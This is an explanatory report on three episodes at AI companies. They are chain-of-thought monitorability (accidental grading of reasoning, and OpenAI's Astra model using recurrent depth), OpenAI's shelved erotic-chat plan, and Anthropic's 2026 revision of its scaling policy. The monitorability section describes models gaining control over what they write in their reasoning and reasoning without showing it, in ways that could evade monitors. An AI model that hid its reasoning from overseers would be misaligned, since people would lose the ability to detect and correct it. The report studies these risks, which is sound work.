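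Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why the chain of thought is worth reading. First, models often write down their plans even when they don't need to, though training could remove this habit. Second, on hard enough tasks models have to write down some of their reasoning, because they can't hold all the intermediate steps internally. The second reason is stronger, but it means only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text.

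They also described ways companies could lose this advantage even if no one decided to grade the reasoning. Very long training on results alone could let the text drift from ordinary English. Training the final answers to look good could also affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both. And a company could adopt a design that lets the model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

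Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that companies release with new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not call for a ban on training that grades the reasoning, and they thought a company might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if such training made a model much better aligned. They also warned that firm commitments could get in the way of better safety methods. The mildness of these recommendations probably made it easier to recruit authors from rival companies, but it also made it hard to tell when a company had departed from the norm.

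### What the companies adopted

In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. Researchers were also making monitorability easier to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a cheap method in which any capable language model rates whether the reasoning is understandable and whether it covers the steps that matter.

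OpenAI did the most. In December 2025 it introduced its own set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In March 2026 it published a study finding that the models of the time were generally poor at deliberately controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. A month later, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data for other developers to use and called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

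Anthropic relied less on readable reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, concluded in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that preserving monitorability had not been a top priority at Anthropic, because the company's arguments that its models were safe did not depend much on it. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. It employed more of the paper's authors than any other organization, but a discussion in a system card does not show how a company trains its models.

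OpenAI made the strongest public promise in September 2026, when it said in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that the model was aligned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would define the limit. Companies face some outside pressure to report in Europe, where the EU's code of practice for general AI models turns this kind of disclosure into a filing to the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

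| Status | Content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Measure monitorability, publish the scores and consider them in decisions (Korbak and colleagues) | How large a loss is too large |
| Stated practice | OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning | OpenAI can change the practice whenever it likes |
| Public promise | OpenAI will not let monitoring decline beyond a limit | Where the limit is, and who decides that a model has crossed it |
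| Reporting duty | Companies that sign the EU code report to the AI Office | How they train the model |

None of these binds a company to train its models in a particular way. A researcher who thought a planned training method would damage the reasoning could cite the paper or the promise, but would still have to persuade whoever ran the training.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have admitted that graders sometimes saw reasoning they were not supposed to see. Anthropic's cases began with Claude Opus 4, released two months before the joint paper. Redwood Research attributed the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities, since Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning. A technical error then exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of its training. Another error, which Anthropic took much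 longer to notice, exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggested checking what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that none of those 100 would show the error is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood Research guessed that noticing the problem would have taken one person a few hours, and that a reliable system for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks. It was speculating from outside the company, but even if the work had taken ten times as long, that would have been a small amount of time for a company of Anthropic's size.

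In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when models' reasoning was graded during training, ran it on past training runs, and found that the company had also graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence about the damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks.

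OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm, because letting the grader see the reasoning had not measurably changed the scores it gave, and the model's results on monitorability tests had stayed fairly steady. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

Doubt remained about rare but important statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those. The penalty would apply to about 15 attempts in every million, too few to change an average. But these training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning such a wish, and OpenAI would lose a warning sign without noticing. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed evidence of this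 kind.

These accidents are some of the better evidence that companies had accepted the norm. Anthropic had not been sure with Opus 4 that it wanted to keep graders away from the reasoning, but it reported the later exposures as errors. OpenAI searched for its own mistakes, showed Redwood Research a draft before publishing, and added missing information at the reviewers' request. Two of Redwood's staff had signed the joint paper, and one of them contributed to the review, so someone who had helped set the norm was checking whether a company had followed it. Redwood could do this only because OpenAI let it. Anthropic's repeated errors suggest that a company can accept a norm without assigning anyone to enforce it.

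### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends the same text through part of the network more than once. Kahn (2026) explained in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that it can make a model considerably cheaper to run. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had cited research on recurrent depth as an example of a design that could make reasoning unreadable.

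A simplified example shows why the number of repetitions matters. In this example, a model has 100 layers that each do one step of work. If it runs them once, as an ordinary model does, it can take about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something down and read it back. If it runs half of them twice, it can take 150 steps. If it runs all of them 50 times, it can take 5,000, and much less of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

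The first reactions assumed that OpenAI might have gone far in this direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had signed the joint paper, said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Both men treated the norm as stricter than its text, because the paper only suggested that developers consider whether to proceed with a design that lacked readable reasoning, and then document their decision.

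Pachocki replied within about four hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the simplified example, if GPT-4 took 100 steps, these models would take no more than about 200. He wrote that he wanted to prevent a race toward models that can't be monitored, "kicked off by confused reporting". Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable.

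This calmed some of the critics, whose replies appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and another of the paper's authors, was not too worried by a doubling but feared it could lead to many more repetitions. Kahn found the same fear among several other experts, who thought rivals would copy the technique and take it further.

OpenAI staff disagreed about how much the norm mattered. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier company trained a large model with unmonitorable reasoning would be among the darkest in AI so far, and that this had not yet happened. His colleague Joshua Achiam thought readable reasoning had always been too fragile to rely on, and opposed making it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful tool is worth keeping until something can replace it. Achiam's objection is a reasonable warning against depending on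 one method, but it doesn't show that giving up the method early would improve safety.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and reported in the system card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. Korbak said that monitors that also had access to the model's actions still worked reliably. He attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to the new design or to direct pressure on the reasoning.

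*Astra is hard to monitor* doubted that intelligence could explain the whole drop, because it was larger than earlier trends predicted. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some design changes and better pretraining help models reason without writing. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling what they write. The study doesn't establish how much design contributed to Astra's decline, but it makes design harder to treat as irrelevant. Pachocki was one of its authors, and Korbak was credited for work he had done before his dismissal.

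### Whether the norm changed training

For the first year or so, following the norm required OpenAI to give up very little. Rewarding results alone was already producing strong models, and hiding the reasoning protected a trade secret. Readable reasoning also helped the company investigate failures. Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. OpenAI would have had good reasons to keep the reasoning readable even without the joint paper, and by Pachocki's account it was already trying to do so in 2024.

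The paper's effect on measurement is easier to see. OpenAI built tests, published them, and reported a result that made its new flagship model look worse. It might have developed some of these tests anyway, since Baker and Pachocki worked there and had studied the subject before the paper. But OpenAI's own research leaders had put their names to the paper's call for this kind of disclosure, which would have made an unfavourable result awkward to leave out.

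OpenAI's limit on recurrent depth is the best candidate for a training decision that the agreement changed. If more repetitions would have made Astra cheaper or more capable, and OpenAI refused them to protect its monitoring, then it followed the norm despite having a reason to break it. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI, however, and training difficulty could also explain the limit. One researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* expected few repetitions because heavily looped models are difficult to train. An internal comparison showing that a deeper version worked better and that OpenAI rejected it would settle the question.

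The decision to release Astra is evidence on the other side. Korbak reported that the model's control over its own reasoning had increased during reinforcement learning. An earlier version might therefore have been easier to monitor, and the joint paper had suggested going back to one as an option. OpenAI released the finished model, arguing that it was better aligned than its predecessor and less likely to break safety restrictions. The paper allowed for that kind of trade-off, so OpenAI did not clearly violate it. But in the first well-documented case of a model becoming more capable and less monitorable, the lower monitorability score did not stop the launch.

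If OpenAI is right that it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, a company can follow the original advice and still lose much of what the advice was meant to protect. Redwood Research had similarly warned, when discussing the accidents, that activists and staff could focus too much on preventing this one kind of training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) described experiments in which training a model specifically to be monitorable made its reasoning more informative. Companies might therefore have to train the reasoning deliberately to keep it useful, although nobody yet knows whether the gains would survive further training or a model trying to evade its monitors.

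Any company that holds back on its own also risks falling behind rivals that don't. Korbak said he would love frontier companies to commit jointly never to train an unmonitorable model at full scale, and Jasmine Wang, another author of the paper, called for a shared standard. Pachocki wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce safety requirements for continued development. An auditor with access to training systems could check whether graders see the reasoning and how often a model repeats its layers. In 2026 outsiders learned what graders saw from the companies' own admissions, and learned about the repeated layers from a leak and a post on X.

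## OpenAI's plan for erotic chat, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. Employees, outside advisers and investors objected, and in March 2026 OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. By then it had dismissed one of the executives who opposed the plan, though it says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. The objectors got the outcome they wanted, but OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve the feature.

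### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least May 2024, when it wrote in a document on how its models should behave that it was exploring whether to allow erotica and other adult material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that this did not mean OpenAI was trying to create AI pornography (Michigan Public, 2024).

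On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a group of outside researchers to advise it on users' mental health. Under OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they would also ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but would have no power over launches. Hours later, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions, including by allowing "erotica for verified adults". Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025).

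The post surprised many employees and executives, Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. Altman had already promised the feature publicly, so anyone who wanted to stop it was asking him to break that promise.

Altman promised erotic chat for December 2025, and OpenAI then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. Some later reports give the first quarter as the original date. In early March OpenAI delayed it again. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. In mid-March the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month.

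On Thursday, March 26, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature, known internally as "Citron mode", without a new release date. OpenAI confirmed the hold. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) says the company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release such a product.

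OpenAI has not revived the plan. ChatGPT still restricted erotic content in September 2026, and the company had set no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had still not launched the feature by early December. In August it had instead begun releasing a stricter mode for teenagers, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). OpenAI tries to enrol young users in it automatically.

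### The objections and the evidence for them

OpenAI briefed the advisory council on the plan in January 2026, and all eight members opposed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, the company had already told them it would go ahead despite their concerns. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also raised objections.

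| Objection | Who raised it | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Minors would get past the age checks | Advisers, Beiermeister | At one point the system classified about 12% of minors as adults |
| Users would become emotionally dependent | Advisers | A study of heavy ChatGPT users, but nothing published on erotic chat |
| Users would chat compulsively, seek more extreme content and neglect real relationships | Staff | None published |
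| Safeguards would let through illegal or non-consensual scenarios | Staff, Beiermeister | Failures during development, but no published failure rate |
| The feature did not fit OpenAI's mission | Staff | None, since this is a judgement about the company's purpose |

The clearest quantitative objection was to the age checks. OpenAI's system guesses a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, without asking everyone for identification. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so at an error rate of 12%, the system would have classified about 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have asked for erotica, but even at an error rate of 0.1%, the system would have misclassified 100,000. OpenAI could have lowered the rate by treating more doubtful users as minors, but that would have blocked more adults.

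OpenAI did not dispute the figure. It told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. But a system can perform as well as other companies' systems and still not be good enough for this purpose. The Financial Times later put the error rate above 10%, so OpenAI may not have improved it much, although the two newspapers may have been describing the same tests.

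Later testing supported the wider worry about protecting minors. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that safeguards OpenAI had promised for its teen version of ChatGPT were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Teenagers depend on those safeguards even when the age check classifies them correctly.

Emotional dependence was harder to measure. In March 2025, OpenAI and a lab at MIT published troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers then suggested prompting people to take a break in very long conversations, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

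The study concerned heavy use in general, so it could not show how much erotica would add to the risk. OpenAI said in March 2026 that there was not enough "empirical evidence" on the subject. Staff at other companies often found that a promised gain in users carried more weight than a harm no one had quantified. OpenAI instead gave the lack of evidence as a reason to wait. The advisers may have persuaded it to be more careful, or it may have already decided to drop the feature and needed a respectable explanation.

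OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers had difficulty making them write it reliably. When engineers trained them on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI also struggled to block non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material while allowing other erotica.

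OpenAI made the plan more cautious. It limited the feature to text, ruling out erotic images, audio and video, and said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. These changes may have been concessions to the objectors, but no published account shows who proposed them.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, led the team that wrote the rules for how people could use OpenAI's products. Before her dismissal, she told colleagues that she opposed the adult mode and doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content or keep adult material away from teenagers. Her concerns became public only when the Journal reported on her case in February 2026.

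OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and TechSpot reports that the colleague made the accusation. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had "made valuable contributions" and that the concerns she had raised at the company played no part in her leaving, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

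The published facts do not show whether her objections contributed to her firing. OpenAI has not released the complaint or the findings of any investigation, and nobody has reported who decided to fire her or whether that person knew her views on the feature. It would also help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she began objecting, and how OpenAI had handled similar accusations against people who supported the plan. She does not appear to have filed a lawsuit, which might have made some of these records public.

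Some commentators suspected another motive. Beiermeister had started a mentoring programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025. In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, Landymore hinted, without direct evidence, that the accusation was connected with the programme and with the Trump administration's campaign against diversity schemes. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed her for genuine misconduct, used misconduct as a pretext, or pursued a complaint harder because she was already unpopular.

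A senior employee, whom the Financial Times did not name, left OpenAI partly because of the plan. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections," the former employee told the newspaper (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* refers to the former employee as "he", so the person was probably not Beiermeister.

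### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

Staff objections probably contributed to the second delay. When OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, it mainly cited other priorities, but according to The Decoder it also admitted that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed, which it had little reason to volunteer. The first delay is easier to explain, because Altman's post had caught much of the company unprepared. OpenAI also began using its age prediction system only around mid-January, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), so it could hardly have relied on that system in December.

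The advisers' unanimous opposition did not change OpenAI's decision in January. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to block launches over qualitative doubts about a model's behaviour, but no report shows that anyone cited this promise over erotic chat. The advisers may have had more effect once the press reported their warning. OpenAI's stated reason for the hold, the need to study emotional attachment, matched one of their two main concerns. Shelving the plan also let OpenAI avoid launching a product that the Journal had reported its advisers unanimously opposed.

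Two people told the Financial Times that some investors questioned risking OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". Altman, by contrast, had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, and in October 2025 the company was trying to raise its number of daily users. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection might have been decisive. That is plausible because OpenAI needed to raise money and sell to businesses, but neither publication described a meeting or demand after which the company changed course.

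Legal exposure can't explain the reversal by itself, because families were already suing OpenAI over harm to their children before Altman announced the plan. But the exposure grew. By March at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week of the decision, OpenAI listed them in a document for investors as among the main risks to its business. Several US states had also passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material.

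OpenAI had also seen users of a competing chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, create fake sexual images of real people, including children. Some regions banned Grok, and in mid-March three teenagers sued xAI over child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's text-only plan would have avoided fake images, but TechSpot reported that the comparison worried investors.

OpenAI's own actions best support competing priorities as the reason for the decision. In the same week, it announced the end of Sora, its video app, and described both it and erotic chat as "side quests". Sriram reported for Reuters that OpenAI wanted to focus on its core products and combine more of its abilities in a single app. An Axios analysis cited in CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) also linked the decision to a shift towards business tools as competition grew.

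OpenAI also dropped Sora, without a similar revolt by its well-being council, so it might have dropped the adult mode even if nobody had objected. But Sora used an enormous amount of computing power for the revenue it earned, whereas erotic text would have cost far less to generate. Much of the remaining work on the adult mode was on age checks and filters, which the objectors, among others, insisted had to work. Their demands may have helped make an otherwise cheap feature expensive and distracting to build.

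At the time of the mid-March report, OpenAI still planned to launch within about a month, although it already knew about the age errors, the advisers' opposition and its employees' worries. Something later therefore probably changed its decision. Between that report and March 26, the public learned of the council's warning, and OpenAI warned investors about the lawsuits and gave up Sora. Bad publicity and the change of strategy are the most likely immediate causes of the cancellation. The staff would deserve more of the credit if an internal document from early March showed that cancellation was recommended because of the safety problems.

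The objectors may have mattered mainly by helping to delay the launch until other pressures grew stronger. If OpenAI had released the feature early in the first quarter, it would have had to take it away from paying users in March, which is harder than cancelling an unreleased one. Insiders who spoke to reporters also gave investors more to worry about. Both effects are plausible, but OpenAI's problems with filtering could have caused much of the delay even without any protest.

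Beiermeister's dismissal shows little about whether her arguments worked, because her warnings may have influenced colleagues who stayed. More than two months after she left, OpenAI shelved the feature, a decision she would presumably have welcomed. That decision does not show that it was safe for employees to oppose the feature. Those who suspected that her objections had contributed to her dismissal had reason to keep quiet, whether or not they were right. Some kept objecting anyway, although most of those quoted in the press were anonymous.

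## Anthropic's 2026 change to its scaling policy

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause AI development whenever its safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, worked at Anthropic on reducing AI risk and had helped devise this kind of policy. He spent a year trying to get a safety rule loosened because he thought it was making Anthropic's safety work worse, whereas safety staff at Google and OpenAI had mostly pressed for more caution or more resources.

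### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out if-then rules, under which a model that reached a defined level of dangerous ability would need specified safeguards. Anthropic later called these levels capability thresholds. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and enough security to protect a model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

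Under the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in May 2025, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless testers could show that it was far enough below it. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

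The promise had an exception that grew over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the 2023 text in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. At first Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. The board could also amend the whole policy.

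### What version 3 put in its place

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

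| Question | Policy of May 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready? | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | No general duty to pause, but a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| How do rivals affect the safeguards? | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless | Anthropic starts from its own plan and promises more if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful |
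| What about security against theft by states? | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| What must Anthropic publish? | Summaries of its tests and safeguards when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals that it may change |

Anthropic commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them.

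Neither duty would apply, however, if Anthropic and a careless rival were both about to build a highly capable model, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be careful. Commercial pressure to cut corners would be greatest in such a race, and Anthropic considers one likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It kept ASL-3 as a minimum for chemical and biological risks, and its Risk Reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

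### Karnofsky's part in the change

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of scaling policies and pitch it to companies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. He says he started pushing for the rewrite the following month, led the drafting, and bears significant responsibility for the result.

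He had no formal authority to make the change, which needed the board's approval. But he could influence it because he advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, knew the policy's history better than almost anyone, and wrote the new draft. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive, and few safety staff had comparable family ties. Some critics objected that his household stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success.

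It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have kept the pause commitment without Karnofsky. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and a pause would have been very expensive, so they had their own reasons to drop the commitment. But the rewrite took a year even with a well-connected advocate, and Karnofsky complained that it should have gone much faster. He probably affected the timing and what replaced the commitment more than the decision to drop it. The Roadmap in particular closely follows his views on which kinds of goals make a company act. A record of what Dario Amodei and the officer thought of the commitment in early 2025 would show how much persuading they needed.

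Karnofsky described a debate within Anthropic about whether the Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old promise had. He named nobody who opposed the change, so it isn't clear whether other safety staff fought it, accepted it reluctantly or agreed with him.

### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky thought rules could be useful, and he credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed many departments to cooperate, including the engineers who ran the product and the staff who dealt with customers blocked by mistake. Everyone knew that the company had publicly committed to the goal and that leaders supported it, so people with other priorities found it harder to put the work off. Ethics staff at other companies had sought this kind of backing for years.

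Karnofsky thought the method worked only when a goal was ambitious but achievable. The next set of safeguards would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the models did not reach the thresholds. Neither option gave them the urgency they had felt when working towards ASL-3.

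Karnofsky's most persuasive point is that he felt enormous pressure to conclude from tests that models were below the higher thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, he thought, do little for the public. He did not believe Anthropic had made an unreasonable call, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure. His account is more credible because he worked at Anthropic and had little to gain by admitting this. Any rule with a severe penalty has the same weakness if the company that would be penalized also decides whether the rule applies.

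Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people build weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected later dangers to go through a similar period of uncertainty, perhaps a long one. He thought a company that stopped during that period would look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat its absence as an opportunity.

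Williams and Freund reached a similar conclusion by comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would leave it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

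### The case for keeping it

Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned its promise to stop just as stopping was about to become difficult, which is when such a promise is most useful. The old policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

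Karnofsky's campaign had started a year earlier, so the change was not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. This only partly answers the critics, because he was campaigning in the expectation that models would reach the higher thresholds, and he argued against waiting until the last possible moment partly because that moment might arrive soon. Anthropic was also already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, so it hadn't dropped the threshold to avoid such analysis altogether.

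Many people had understood the promise as firm. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, though he had seen few specific examples of people making major decisions because of it. If employees did use the policy to reassure outsiders or recruits, they lent their own credibility to a promise without having any say over whether Anthropic kept it.

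Williams and Freund also thought a pause would be a credible sign of danger, because the company would be giving up money by pausing. They doubted that a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction as a pause if Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high and then justified releasing the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports.

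The critics' strongest reply to Karnofsky's point about the tests is that Anthropic could have changed who judged the results. Outside assessors with no stake in the company would feel less pressure to find a model safe. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for this, and it required such reviews only for highly capable models whose public reports it had heavily redacted. Williams and Freund answered that Anthropic could have helped create such organisations by committing to work with them. It could also have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level, without giving up much.

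The old promise made it harder for Anthropic to proceed, though calling it the company's one binding constraint goes too far, because it had a broad exception and the board could rewrite it. Karnofsky cited the long effort needed for version 3 as proof that Anthropic couldn't revise its commitments whenever it liked. Giving up the promise was a real loss because leaders could escape it only slowly and in public, even if they would probably have done so eventually.

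### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on February 9, about two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy appeared. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a wider set of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

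The letter did not mention the scaling policy or criticise any particular decision. Sharma may have known about the coming change, since he worked on the safeguards that the policy required, but nothing published shows that he did or that he left because of it. The dates alone are not enough to count him as an internal opponent of the revision. His complaints were too general for Anthropic to answer or correct, unlike the specific ones Jan Leike made when he left OpenAI, which its leaders had to answer.

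### Relying on judgement

The best evidence for the flexible approach is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a group of models with strong hacking abilities. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had these models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then it limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay. The old policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise to keep studying the danger, so leaders used their own judgement to choose a delay that the old thresholds would not have required.

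Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had included version 3 in a list of nine criticisms of the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's defence of the revision as a need for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepted that the safety measures Amodei listed had been expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Holding back Mythos also postponed a release but did not stop development, and stopping development was the harder part of the old promise. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is a closer test of whether it will slow development without the old rule.

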